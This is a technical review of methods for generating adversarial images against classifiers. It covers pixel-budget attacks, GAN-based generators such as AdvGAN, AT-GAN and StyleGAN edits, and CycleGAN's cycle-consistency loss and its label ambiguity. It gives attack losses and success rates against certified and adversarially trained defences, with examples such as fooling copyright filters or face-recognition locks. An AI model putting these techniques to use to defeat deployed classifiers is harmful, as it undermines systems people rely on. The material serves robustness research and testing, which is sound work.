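# Generating Adversarial Examples from Unpaired Data with Generative Models and Cycle Consistency

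## Adversarial examples, generative models and unpaired data

An adversarial example is an input made to fool a machine-learning model, though people still judge it correctly. Most research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes such as "stop sign" or "cat". The usual attack changes the pixels of one photograph very slightly. Another approach is to train a generative model, a program that produces images, to output whole pictures that the classifier gets wrong, such as a street in fog or a face with different make-up. The model has to learn what fog or make-up looks like, often from unpaired data, meaning two separate collections of images with no before-and-after views of the same scene. To keep each output tied to its source, the attacker can add a cycle-consistency loss, which penalizes the difference between an image and the result of translating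 it to the other collection's style and back. Testers use the same methods to find a model's failures before an attacker does.

### Attacks within a pixel budget

Call the attacked model $C$, the image $x$ and its correct answer $y$. A loss $L$ measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that makes this loss as large as possible while no pixel value moves by more than a budget $\varepsilon$:

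$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(C(x+\delta),\, y)$$

The max norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty$, is the largest change to any single value. Some attackers instead limit the $L_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attack under either limit is called norm-bounded. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found essentially these rules in well over fifty papers on defences.

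An ordinary digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Under a budget of 8/255, an attacker can change a value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128. This change is small, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values and the attacker may change them all. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used a linear model to show why this is enough. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If the attacker shifts each of $n$ values by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the total moves by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The effect therefore grows with $n$, even though the max norm of the change stays at $\varepsilon$.

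The same paper applied the idea to neural networks as the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, $x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$. On GoogLeNet, an image classifier, a step the size of the smallest unit in an 8-bit image changed the predicted class. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied projected gradient descent (PGD), a stronger version that takes many small steps and brings the image back within the budget after each one.

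Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, gives a practical reason for having a budget. Each changed image needs a correct label, and paying people to label every attack image is slow and expensive, so researchers copy the label from the nearby original. On this account the budget should be as large as it can be without changing the class, and Goodfellow calls it a common misconception that the changes have to be invisible. Mądry and colleagues put more weight on perception and choose the permitted changes to capture which images look similar to people.

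Copying labels works only as well as the distance measure. Goodfellow compared several measures on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. In the $L_2$ norm, a 4 and a 9 were only 2.83 apart, while strong random noise moved a 4 by 4.8 without making it a different digit. In the max norm, the noise moved the image by only 0.3, less than the 0.76 between the closest pair of different digits (leaving out the 1s, many of which look like 7s). A small max-norm change is therefore fair evidence that an image still means the same thing.

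However, a large change in pixel values is not evidence that the image has lost its meaning. Gilmer and colleagues point out that moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but a large one under any of these norms. Where black meets white, the shift can change a pixel value by the full 255 steps, about thirty times the budget of 8. A fog filter might raise dark asphalt from 40 to 160, a change of fifteen times the budget, and any driver would still recognise the road. Turning black hair blond exceeds the budget across a whole region of a portrait, but the portrait still shows the same person.

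### Unrestricted adversarial examples

An unrestricted adversarial example can be any distance from an existing input, as long as it keeps its meaning for people. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) defines one as any realistic image that a classifier labels differently from people, which includes norm-bounded examples as a special case. In the paper's example, an attacker limited to perturbing an existing stop sign can put stickers on it, while an unrestricted attacker can make a new sign in another font or a smaller size, as long as people still read it as a stop sign.

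*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) lists colour, rotation and style among the attributes that such attacks change. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) add hair colour in portraits and the colour of background walls, which look natural in many colours. They also turn the informal idea into a definition with three testable conditions. Part of the motive for such attacks is that older ones have become less effective. According to *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025), small changes fool classifiers less reliably as defences improve, especially when one image must work on several models.

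The name can mislead, since the image must still show certain content. How much this limits the attacker depends on their purpose. Gilmer and colleagues describe someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to get past an automatic copyright filter. The streamer can crop or visibly alter the picture, but viewers must still be able to watch the match. A spammer has more freedom and can use any image that carries the advertisement. Neither needs an imperceptible change, and Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where an attacker would need one but found no compelling case.

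An attack that translates a sunny street into a foggy one starts from a particular picture, and the correct label for that picture must remain correct for the output. This requirement is called label preservation. A limit on how much the pixels can change is enough to make it plausible. Without that limit, the attack needs another way to preserve the label, and someone has to check that the label still applies.

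### Access, goals and success

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute how each pixel affects the loss. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs. Goodfellow warns that authors use "black box" inconsistently, for anything from no access to the model to unlimited queries, and the number of queries matters in practice. *Latent Geometric Chords* reports that one earlier black-box attack based on image translation needs hundreds of thousands of queries, while another that searches inside a face generator needs under 20,000.

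An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce the specific wrong answer the attacker chose. An intruder trying to get through a door with face recognition needs a targeted attack, because the door stays locked if the system mistakes the intruder for another stranger.

Adversarial examples transfer when those made to fool one model also fool another. An attacker who cannot query the target model can therefore build a substitute and make examples against it, which may also fool the target. Using several substitutes makes this more likely. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2016) that Goodfellow reproduces, a fifth classifier correctly classified at most 6% of the images made to fool four others, though it had not been used to make them.

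Adversarial training defends a classifier by training it to classify attacked images correctly. Mądry and colleagues obtained an MNIST classifier that kept more than 89% accuracy against their strongest attacks, and one for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, that kept 46%. A certified defence proves that no change to a particular image within a stated distance can alter the classifier's answer. Song and colleagues examined a defence by Kolter and Wong that gives such a proof for 94.2% of the MNIST test images at a distance of 0.1. The proof does not cover larger changes, such as applying a fog filter or changing a person's hair colour.

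The attack success rate is the share of attempted examples on which the attacked model gives the wrong answer, or the answer the attacker chose. Fazlija and colleagues leave out images that the model already got wrong, since otherwise an attacker could claim success without changing anything. For unrestricted examples, the correct label is also uncertain. Suppose a generator makes 100 images, the classifier disagrees with the intended label on 90, and people agree with that label on only 60 of those 90. The attack has then succeeded 60 times, because the classifier may have been right about the other 30.

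### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, can supply images for such attacks. The design comes from Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, and consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator $G$ takes a list of random numbers $z$, the latent code, and turns it into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the real collection. Both train on one quantity:

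$$\min_G \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is an average, over real images in the first term and over random codes in the second. Training updates $D$ to increase the sum, by giving real images a high probability and generated ones a low one, and updates $G$ to decrease it, by generating images that $D$ classifies as real. The paper compares $G$ to counterfeiters and $D$ to police. In theory, given enough capacity and training, the generated images end up with the same distribution as the real ones, and $D$ can do no better than output one half for every image. In practice, the generator can collapse and turn many different codes into the same image.

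Small changes to the latent code tend to produce coherent changes in the image, so an attacker can search among codes instead of pixels and stay close to images that look real. In the original GAN paper, for example, moving in a straight line from one code to another gradually turned one handwritten digit into a different one.

The original GAN gives no control over what the image shows. Mirza and Osindero (2014), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, solved this by giving both networks a class label as an extra input. Their generator took 100 random numbers and a label from 0 to 9 and produced an image of the requested digit. An attacker can also use the label as the image's intended correct class, but this is useful only to the extent that the generator produces images that match their labels.

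Recent unrestricted attacks often use a pretrained diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise step by step, as *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) describes.

### From one image at a time to a trained generator

The PGD attack works on one image and starts again from nothing on the next. A generator can do the work once, in training, and afterwards attack any input in a single pass. AdvGAN is an early example, from Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*. Its generator takes a clean image $x$ instead of random numbers, and outputs a change $G(x)$. The sum $x + G(x)$ then goes both to a discriminator and to the attacked model. The training loss has three parts:

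$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}$$

The attack loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ falls as the attacked model's prediction moves towards the attacker's target class. The generator's GAN loss falls when the discriminator cannot distinguish the altered image from real images of the original class. The hinge term is zero until the $L_2$ size of the change passes a chosen limit, and grows from there. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the three terms.

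Xiao and colleagues report that their generator produces 1,000 adversarial examples in less than 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for the fast gradient sign method and more than three hours for an attack that optimises each image separately. These times exclude training the generator. They call the attack "semi-whitebox" because training needs white-box access but the finished generator does not.

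AdvGAN also fooled undefended models almost every time. The conference version of *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (2018) reports targeted success rates of 97.1% to 98.3% on three MNIST classifiers, within a max-norm budget of 0.3, and of 94.7% and 99.3% on two CIFAR-10 classifiers, within 8/255. In one MNIST test, removing the discriminator lowered the rate from 98.3% to 91.1%, so the discriminator, which was included to make the images realistic, also helped fool the classifier. In the black-box setting, Xiao and colleagues trained a copy of the attacked model from its outputs and attacked the copy. With a fixed copy, the success rates on the CIFAR-10 models were 10.3% and 13.3%. When they kept retraining the copy on the generator's latest images, the rates rose to 78.5% and 81.8%.

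AdvGAN was less effective against a defended model. The adversarially trained MNIST classifier that Mądry's group had published as a public challenge correctly classified 88.93% of AdvGAN's images in the semi-whitebox setting and 92.76% in the black-box setting. The black-box result still ranked first among black-box attacks, which shows how hard the model was to fool within the perturbation limit. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, also cautions that AdvGAN's advantage over the older attacks may not hold against a wider set of attacks and defences.

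AdvGAN is still a norm-bounded attack. Song and colleagues note that the bound allowed Xiao and colleagues to assume that the label had not changed, whereas Song's group had to ask people whether it had.

### Two meanings of "without paired data"

AdvGAN learns without pairs of clean and adversarial images, in the sense that it trains on clean images alone. It does not need an adversarial version of each image because the attack loss measures whether the generator's changes fool the target classifier. But such pairs are easy to produce, since the fast gradient sign method can quickly make an adversarial version of a photograph.

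Matched images from two domains are much harder to get. A domain is a collection of images of one kind, such as sunny streets or foggy streets. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, call data paired when each source image comes with its counterpart in the target domain, and unpaired when there are two sets of images without known matches. A paired set for fog would need the same street from the same spot, with the same cars and pedestrians, once in sunshine and once in fog. For some tasks no counterpart can exist, such as a photograph of a particular horse as a zebra. In the following sections, "unpaired data" always means images from two domains without known matches.

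A discriminator cannot make up for the missing matches, because it compares generated images with the foggy collection as a whole. Zhu and colleagues point out that infinitely many translations produce the same overall distribution. A generator could turn every sunny street into a convincing picture of some other street in fog without increasing the GAN loss. If the other street has no stop sign, the label "stop sign" is wrong and a classifier that rejects it has made no mistake, so the attack fails. The cycle-consistency loss addresses this by penalising translations from which the original cannot be recovered.

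## Misclassified images generated from scratch with a conditional GAN

An attacker who can use a picture of any stop sign doesn't need a source image. Song and colleagues developed an attack for this case in 2018. They use a conditional GAN to generate images of a chosen class, searching its latent codes until the attacked model misclassifies an image. The chosen class serves as the correct label.

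### The generator and the search

Their generator is an auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN), which Odena, Olah and Shlens published in 2017. As in Mirza and Osindero's conditional GAN, the generator takes random numbers $z$ and a label $y$ and outputs an image $G(z, y)$. An additional network, the auxiliary classifier $A$, learns to predict the labels of both real and generated images. The generator's loss falls when the discriminator scores its image as real and when $A$ predicts the requested class, so ignoring the label would raise the loss. Training needs labelled images, but they don't have to be paired. Song and colleagues used every image in each dataset, including the test images, because they assumed an attacker can collect many images. When they trained the classifier under attack themselves, they used only the training images.

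Once training ends the generator stays fixed, and the attack changes only the latent code. Let $y_s$ be the class the attacker requests, $y_t$ the wrong answer the attacker wants, and $C(y \mid x)$ the probability that the attacked model assigns to class $y$. The search starts at a random code $z^0$ of $m$ numbers and takes gradient steps to reduce the sum of three terms, the second multiplied by a weight $\lambda_1$ and the third by a weight $\lambda_2$:

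$$\mathcal{L}_0 = -\log C(y_t \mid G(z, y_s))$$

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max(|z_i - z_i^0| - r,\, 0)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = -\log A(y_s \mid G(z, y_s))$$

$\mathcal{L}_0$ is the attack loss, and it falls as the attacked model $C$ becomes more confident in the wrong answer. $\mathcal{L}_1$ is zero while every number in the code stays within $r$ of its starting value, and grows beyond that. It mainly keeps the images varied, since without it searches from different starting codes might all end at the same image. It probably also helps to preserve the label, because a random code usually gives a proper image of the requested class and a nearby code should too. $\mathcal{L}_2$ falls when the auxiliary classifier $A$ still recognises the requested class. Song and colleagues expected $A$'s mistakes to be largely unrelated to $C$'s. If so, an image that $A$ classifies as a 4 and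 $C$ as a 9 is more likely to be a 4.

In the MNIST runs, $r$ was 0.1 and a search took 100 or 500 steps. If a search fails to fool the model, the algorithm restarts from a new code. A variant of the attack also adds a small noise pattern to the generated image and optimises it together with the code. Song and colleagues explain why small moves in the code are enough by reusing the linear argument from the fast gradient sign method, that many small shifts, in this case in the latent values, add up to a large change in the classifier's score.

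### Success against defended classifiers

The experiments used MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CelebA (celebrity faces, classified as female or male). Song and colleagues left out CIFAR-10 because its classes are harder for people to label unambiguously. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled each generated image, and their majority vote served as its true label. Workers could also answer "N/A" if an image looked illegitimate or belonged to no class. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority vote matched the official label 99.6% of the time.

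| Attacked classifier | Dataset | Success of norm-bounded attacks | Generated images that workers confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified defence of Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang | MNIST | at most 35.0% | 86.6% |
| Certified defence of Kolter and Wong | MNIST | at most 5.8% | 88.8% |
| Adversarially trained network of Mądry's group | MNIST | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet | SVHN | 59.9% | 84.2% |
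| Adversarially trained ResNet | CelebA | 20.5% | 91.1% |

For the certified defences, the norm-bounded figure is a proven upper bound on the attack success rate at a perturbation budget of 0.1. For the other classifiers, it is the measured success rate of PGD or, on MNIST, of the best published attack.

The last two columns measure different things. A norm-bounded attack starts from ordinary images and fails on many of them. The search for generated images restarts until it fools the classifier, so the last column gives only the share of those images on which workers agreed with the requested class. The rates would be lower if failed searches counted as attempts. The table does show that a search can find mistakes in well-defended classifiers on demand, and that people find most of the generated images easy to label.

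A norm-bounded attack can reach similar success rates with a larger budget. Song and colleagues raised the PGD budget to 0.31 and 0.2 against the two certified defences, which brought success to 86.0% and 83.5%. They then showed workers an adversarial image next to a real digit and asked which was synthetic. Workers picked out the PGD image 92.9% and 87.6% of the time, and the AC-GAN image 76.8% and 78.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The generated digits were therefore harder to spot, though still far from passing as real. One reviewer of Song and colleagues' paper doubted that the comparison would carry over to photographs. The reviewer thought the PGD images looked like normal digits on a fuzzy background, which is easy to notice on MNIST but might be much harder to notice in a richer scene.

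Most of the images did not fool other models. Song and colleagues took the digits that workers had confirmed and that always fooled the Mądry group's network, and tested them on other classifiers. The same architecture without adversarial training classified 95.1% of them correctly, and the Kolter and Wong classifier 84.3%. With the added noise pattern, which could change a pixel by up to 0.3, these figures fell to 78.3% and 63.0%.

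### Why the certificates still hold

A certificate covers only the images within a distance $\varepsilon$ of one particular image. The AC-GAN attack doesn't modify an existing image, so its output need not be that close to any certified image. If a generated 4 were within 0.1 of a certified 4, the classifier would have to classify it correctly, so every misclassified 4 that the search finds must be more than 0.1 away from every certified 4.

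Most of the space of recognisable digits lies outside the small perturbation regions around dataset images. In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) generated digits that fool certified classifiers. They picked ten that looked much like the training data and searched the training set for close matches. The nearest training image was 0.838 away in the max norm, more than eight times the usual budget of 0.1. Shifting a stroke by one pixel can produce a distance this large.

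Computing a certificate at the generated image itself would not help a defender. If the classifier labels a generated 4 as a 9, the certificate can only prove that the classifier labels nearby images as 9 too. Song and colleagues state that their result does not break the certified defence, because their attack assumes a different threat model. Another reviewer of their paper called the results on defended classifiers "somewhat misleading" for the same reason.

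### How far the label can be trusted

An image generated from scratch has no labelled original, so its label depends on the generator, the auxiliary classifier and the workers. The loss function includes a term for the auxiliary classifier, but Song and colleagues' appendix gives its weight, $\lambda_2$, as zero for every MNIST run, including both attacks on certified defences. The auxiliary classifier therefore helped to train the generator but played no part in those searches. Only the generator's conditioning and the penalty for moving away from the starting code kept the images looking like the intended digit.

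Workers confirmed only 48.3% of the supposed 1s generated against one certified defence and 57.3% of those against the other, compared with between 80.8% and 96.8% for every other digit. About half of the "misclassified 1s" therefore did not look like 1s to people, perhaps because a single stroke leaves little room for change. Majority voting also hides some disagreement, since all five workers chose the same label for only about half of the generated images, with some variation between datasets.

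Song and colleagues give a theoretical reason to trust the generator over the classifier when their labels differ. A generator expands a short code into a large image, while a classifier reduces a large image to a few scores. For random linear maps, they prove a bound on how much a small input change can move the average output, and the bound is lower when there are few inputs and many outputs. The generator should therefore be less sensitive to small input changes than the classifier. But the proof assumes that the weights are independent of one another, and there is no reason to expect this of trained weights, so the worker counts are much better evidence.

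### Retraining the generator

The latent search begins again for every image. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, moved the work into training, as AdvGAN had done for norm-bounded changes. They first train a conditional GAN in the normal way. Then they copy its generator and retrain the copy, $G_{\text{att}}$, while the original, $G_{\text{orig}}$, stays fixed:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_z\big[H(C(G_{\text{att}}(z,y)),\, y_t)\big] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_z\big[\|G_{\text{orig}}(z,y) + \rho - G_{\text{att}}(z,y)\|_2\big]$$

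$H$ is the cross-entropy, which falls as the attacked model's output approaches the wrong class $y_t$, and $\rho$ is small random noise. The second term keeps each new image close to the one the original generator would have made from the same code and label. This reintroduces a pixel distance, but as a penalty rather than a fixed limit, and the distance is measured from a generated image. Wang and colleagues note that with a very large $\beta$ the method resembles a norm-bounded attack.

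AT-GAN is retrained so that any random code should give an adversarial image at once. Wang and colleagues report that it generates 1,000 images in 0.2 seconds, excluding training time, compared with 1.8 seconds for PGD and at least two and a half minutes for the latent search. On four MNIST classifiers with PGD-style adversarial training, AT-GAN succeeded on 90.0% to 99.7% of images, compared with 44.5% to 87.8% for the latent search and 5.9% to 81.1% for PGD. On CelebA classifiers with the same kind of training, AT-GAN succeeded on 97.8% to 99.6%. Transfer was weaker. Images made against one MNIST network fooled another 65.3% of the time if it was undefended, and 17.2% to 27.9% of the time if it had some kind of adversarial training.

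Wang and colleagues also argue that AT-GAN's images have nearly the same distribution as real data, but their own figures make this hard to accept. One defended MNIST classifier misclassifies 0.9% of real digits and 91.4% of AT-GAN's digits. If the distributions were nearly the same, the error rates would be too. Either the generated digits differ systematically from real ones, or many of them no longer show the requested digit. We can't tell which from the success rates, because Wang and colleagues judged realism from sample images and two-dimensional plots of the data, without having workers label the outputs.

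The experiments by Dunn and colleagues, who also retrained a conditional generator with an attack loss, are more informative on this point because they did pay workers to check the labels. In the untargeted attack, workers agreed with the requested digit on 90% of the images made against an undefended classifier and 80% of those made against Kolter and Wong's certified classifier, which was harder to fool. In the realism test, workers had to find the one generated digit among ten images. They missed it half the time in the attack on the certified classifier. If it had been indistinguishable from the others, they would have missed it 90% of the time.

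Dunn and colleagues traced the difficulty to a conflict between the two training losses. At each step, they compared the directions in which the ordinary GAN loss and the attack loss pushed the generator's weights. When they trained from scratch on both losses, the two directions became almost exactly opposite. Starting from a trained GAN reduced the conflict, but the attack loss could still dominate, and then nearly every image fooled the classifier but looked visibly wrong. They therefore applied the attack loss only on a randomly chosen share of the training steps. An attacker can raise that share to fool the classifier more often or lower it to make the images more realistic.

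The same approach works on larger pictures, but it can lower their quality. Dunn and colleagues retrained BigGAN, which generates images in the thousand classes of ImageNet, and after 40 steps more than 99% of its images fooled the classifier. In the harder targeted attacks, the Inception Score, an automatic measure of image quality, typically fell from 70 to 12. They did not have workers label the ImageNet images.

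### Editing generated images with StyleGAN

*Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) returns to searching with a fixed generator, but uses a much better one, StyleGAN. StyleGAN converts the latent code into style variables, which act at each layer of the network, and adds separate noise variables for fine detail. In a model trained on bedrooms, the top layers control the camera's viewpoint, the middle layers the furniture and the bottom layers the colours and materials. An attacker can therefore choose what kind of change to make.

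The attack generates an image and then adjusts its style variables $s$ in small steps:

$$s \leftarrow s - \eta\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_s J(C(G(s, n)),\, y_t)\big)$$

Here $n$ is the noise variables, $\eta$ is the step size and $J$ is the classifier's loss for the wrong class $y_t$. In an untargeted attack, $y_t$ is the class to which the classifier initially gave the lowest probability. The attacker can update the noise variables in the same way. The search stops as soon as the classifier is wrong, usually after two to ten steps. This keeps the edited image close to the starting image without a limit on pixel changes.

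Labels held up far better than in the earlier work. Poursaeed and colleagues had three workers label each of 4,800 adversarial images from LSUN, a collection of scenes and objects, and the majority matched the true label on 99.2% of them. The rate was 99.7% after changes to the noise variables and 98.7% after changes to the style variables, which in a few cases left the picture unrecognisable. A separate test asked workers whether images were real or generated:

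| Images | Share that workers labelled as real |
|---|---|
| Unaltered StyleGAN images | 74.7% |
| Adversarial, noise variables changed | 74.3% |
| Adversarial, style variables changed | 70.8% |

The attack thus reduced apparent realism by less than four percentage points, but only relative to other generated images. Workers also judged 2,400 real photographs, but Poursaeed and colleagues do not report the results for these, so the test does not support their stronger claim that the adversarial images look indistinguishable from natural ones.

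The label check also did not cover the face images. On CelebA-HQ, a set of high-resolution portraits, the attack made a classifier label men as women and women as men. Poursaeed and colleagues observed that some of the edits removed a man's beard or made a woman's face more masculine. Those edits make the picture look more like the class that the classifier then predicts, so without human labels it is impossible to tell how many of its predictions were mistakes.

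Poursaeed and colleagues also tested randomized smoothing, a certified defence for ImageNet in which the classifier takes a vote over its predictions for many noisy copies of an image. Its accuracy was 63.1% on clean images, 37.8% on noise-based adversarial images and 21.7% on style-based ones. The defence's guarantee covers only changes below a certain $L_2$ size, and they say the distances between the original and adversarial images are large. As before, the results therefore don't contradict the guarantee, although they describe the defence as broken.

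### No source image

The training and search losses in these attacks never compare the output with a photograph. The latent search keeps its code near a randomly sampled one, and AT-GAN keeps its output near an image from its original generator. Fazlija and colleagues' definition of an unrestricted adversarial example excludes such attacks because it requires an original image that the model classified correctly.

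StyleGAN partly solves this problem. Poursaeed and colleagues can take a real portrait, search for the style and noise values that reproduce it most closely, and begin the attack from there. They then edit StyleGAN's reconstruction of the portrait, which lacks anything the generator cannot reproduce. They report that the reconstructions are especially faithful for faces.

Many uses require a particular image. For example, testing whether a driving model still recognises the stop sign at a certain junction in fog requires a picture of that junction. A conditional GAN given only the label "stop sign" can meet its training objective by generating any stop sign, on any street.

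## CycleGAN and what its cycle-consistency loss preserves

CycleGAN translates a given image into another domain. Zhu and colleagues designed it for image editing, such as turning summer landscapes into winter ones, so it has no attack loss. Later attacks add one and assume that the cycle-consistency loss keeps the source image's label correct for the translated image.

### Two generators and two discriminators

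Let $X$ be the source domain, for example photographs taken by day, and $Y$ the target domain, photographs taken by night. CycleGAN trains two generators together. From here on, $G$ always translates from $X$ to $Y$, and $F$ translates from $Y$ back to $X$. Each generator has its own discriminator. $D_Y$ learns to tell real night pictures from the outputs of $G$, and $D_X$ learns to tell real day pictures from the outputs of $F$. The loss for $G$ and $D_Y$ is the original GAN loss with a source image $x$ in place of the random code, and with $y$ now standing for an image from $Y$, not a label:

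$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(G, D_Y) = \mathbb{E}_{y}[\log D_Y(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log(1 - D_Y(G(x)))]$$

$F$ and $D_X$ have the same loss with the domains exchanged. In practice, Zhu and colleagues replaced the logarithms with squared errors, which made training more stable. Their discriminators classify overlapping 70 by 70 pixel patches, so they are more sensitive to texture and local detail than to the layout of a whole scene.

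These two losses only compare collections. The cycle-consistency loss adds a comparison for each individual image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}(G, F) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\|F(G(x)) - x\|_1\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\|G(F(y)) - y\|_1\big]$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute differences between pixel values. The first term starts from a day picture and the second from a night picture. The full objective is the sum

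$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(G, D_Y) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(F, D_X) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}(G, F)$$

with $\lambda = 10$ in all of Zhu and colleagues' experiments. The generators minimise it and the discriminators maximise it.

If $G$ turned two different day pictures into the same night picture, $F$ could recover only one of them, and the cycle loss would be above zero. A loss of zero therefore means that $G$ turns different day pictures into different night pictures. The loss doesn't constrain what $G(x)$ shows, as long as $F$ can recover $x$ from it.

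For some tasks Zhu and colleagues added an identity loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{identity}}(G, F) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\|G(y) - y\|_1\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\|F(x) - x\|_1\big]$$

The identity loss trains each generator to return an image unchanged if it already belongs to the target domain. Without this term, a generator trained to turn Monet's paintings into photographs often changed a daytime scene into a sunset. The other losses allow this because $F$ can learn to restore the daytime colours.

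To measure what each loss contributes, Zhu and colleagues used Cityscapes, a set of street photographs with label maps that mark each pixel as road, car, tree and so on. They trained without the matches between photographs and maps, then used the matches to score the translations. They scored each generated photograph by running a separate segmentation network on it and comparing the result with the original label map. Class overlap is the area where the two maps agree on a class, divided by the area where either has it, averaged over classes.

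| Training loss | Map to photo: correct pixels | Map to photo: class overlap | Photo to map: correct pixels | Photo to map: class overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle loss alone | 22% | 0.02 | 10% | 0.02 |
| GAN losses alone | 51% | 0.08 | 53% | 0.07 |
| Both (CycleGAN) | 52% | 0.11 | 58% | 0.16 |
| pix2pix, trained on matched pairs | 71% | 0.18 | 85% | 0.32 |

When CycleGAN turned photographs into label maps, adding the cycle loss hardly changed the share of correct pixels but more than doubled the class overlap. With the GAN losses alone, the generator had collapsed and produced the same map for every photograph. Street scenes are evidently so alike that one typical map gets about half the pixels right. The cycle loss prevented this collapse, because $F$ cannot recover different photographs from identical maps. CycleGAN still performed much worse than the system trained on pairs.

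### Swapped labels with zero cycle loss

Suppose $X$ contains daytime photographs and $Y$ contains nighttime photographs, and each collection is half cats and half dogs. A faithful $G$ darkens the picture and leaves the animal unchanged. Another $G$ darkens the picture but also swaps cats and dogs, and its $F$ brightens the picture and swaps them back. This second $G$ still produces half cats and half dogs, so $D_Y$ cannot distinguish its outputs from those of the faithful $G$. The cycle loss is also zero, because a day cat becomes a night dog and then returns as the same day cat. The second pair therefore matches the faithful pair on every loss, even though labels copied from the source images are all wrong.

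The classifier's correct answers would then count as successful attacks. An attack loss can make this worse because it rewards the generator whenever the classifier's answer differs from the copied label. The swap achieves that easily, whereas the faithful translation has to fool a classifier that may recognise cats well at night.

Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, proved that the problem is general. Let $\varphi$ be any invertible map that rearranges the images of $X$ without changing their distribution, such as the exchange of cats and dogs. Suppose $G$ and $F$ have zero loss, and define $G'(x) = G(\varphi(x))$ and $F'(y) = \varphi^{-1}(F(y))$. Because $\varphi(x)$ has the same distribution as $x$, the outputs of $G'$ match the target collection as well as those of $G$ do. The cycle also closes:

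$$F'(G'(x)) = \varphi^{-1}(F(G(\varphi(x)))) = \varphi^{-1}(\varphi(x)) = x$$

Moriakov and colleagues also proved the converse, that any two perfect solutions differ by exactly one such rearrangement. There are usually infinitely many of these rearrangements. For example, if an invertible generator can produce the images from Gaussian noise, every rotation of the noise gives a smooth rearrangement of the images.

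The identity loss does not remove the ambiguity. A $G$ that can tell day from night could return night pictures unchanged, as the loss requires, and still swap the animals in day pictures. Moriakov and colleagues analyse a different version that penalises the distance between an image and its translation, $\|G(x) - x\|$. This version does penalise redrawing the animal, but when the domains look very different, even a faithful translation has to change most of the pixels, so the weight on this term has to stay small.

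Moriakov and colleagues tested the effect on brain scans by translating between two kinds of magnetic resonance image. Without the identity term, mirroring the outputs left to right raised the loss only from 0.83 to 1.01, though the mirrored images were far from the true scans. With the identity term at a weight of 10, the loss was 0.46 for the normal outputs and 2.31 for the mirrored ones, so the term helped to rule out mirroring. The researchers still advise against using CycleGAN to translate between very different kinds of image in critical tasks such as medical imaging, where unpaired translation can also invent features.

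Trained networks do learn wrong rearrangements. Moriakov and colleagues trained a CycleGAN to translate MNIST digits into MNIST digits, where the natural solution is to leave each image unchanged. The network instead tended to permute the digits, for example turning 2s into 6s and 6s into 2s. Zhu and colleagues had seen the same kind of error in their own system, which sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings. They thought fixing it might require some labelled data.

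### Why faithful translations are still common

It is surprising that CycleGAN so often finds a sensible solution when so many wrong ones have zero loss. In *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings*, Galanti, Wolf and Benaim (2017) discuss an earlier system that matches handbags with shoes of a similar style. It could have turned striped bags into checked shoes and checked bags into striped shoes without a penalty from either kind of loss. They conclude that the cycle loss cannot explain why such systems work.

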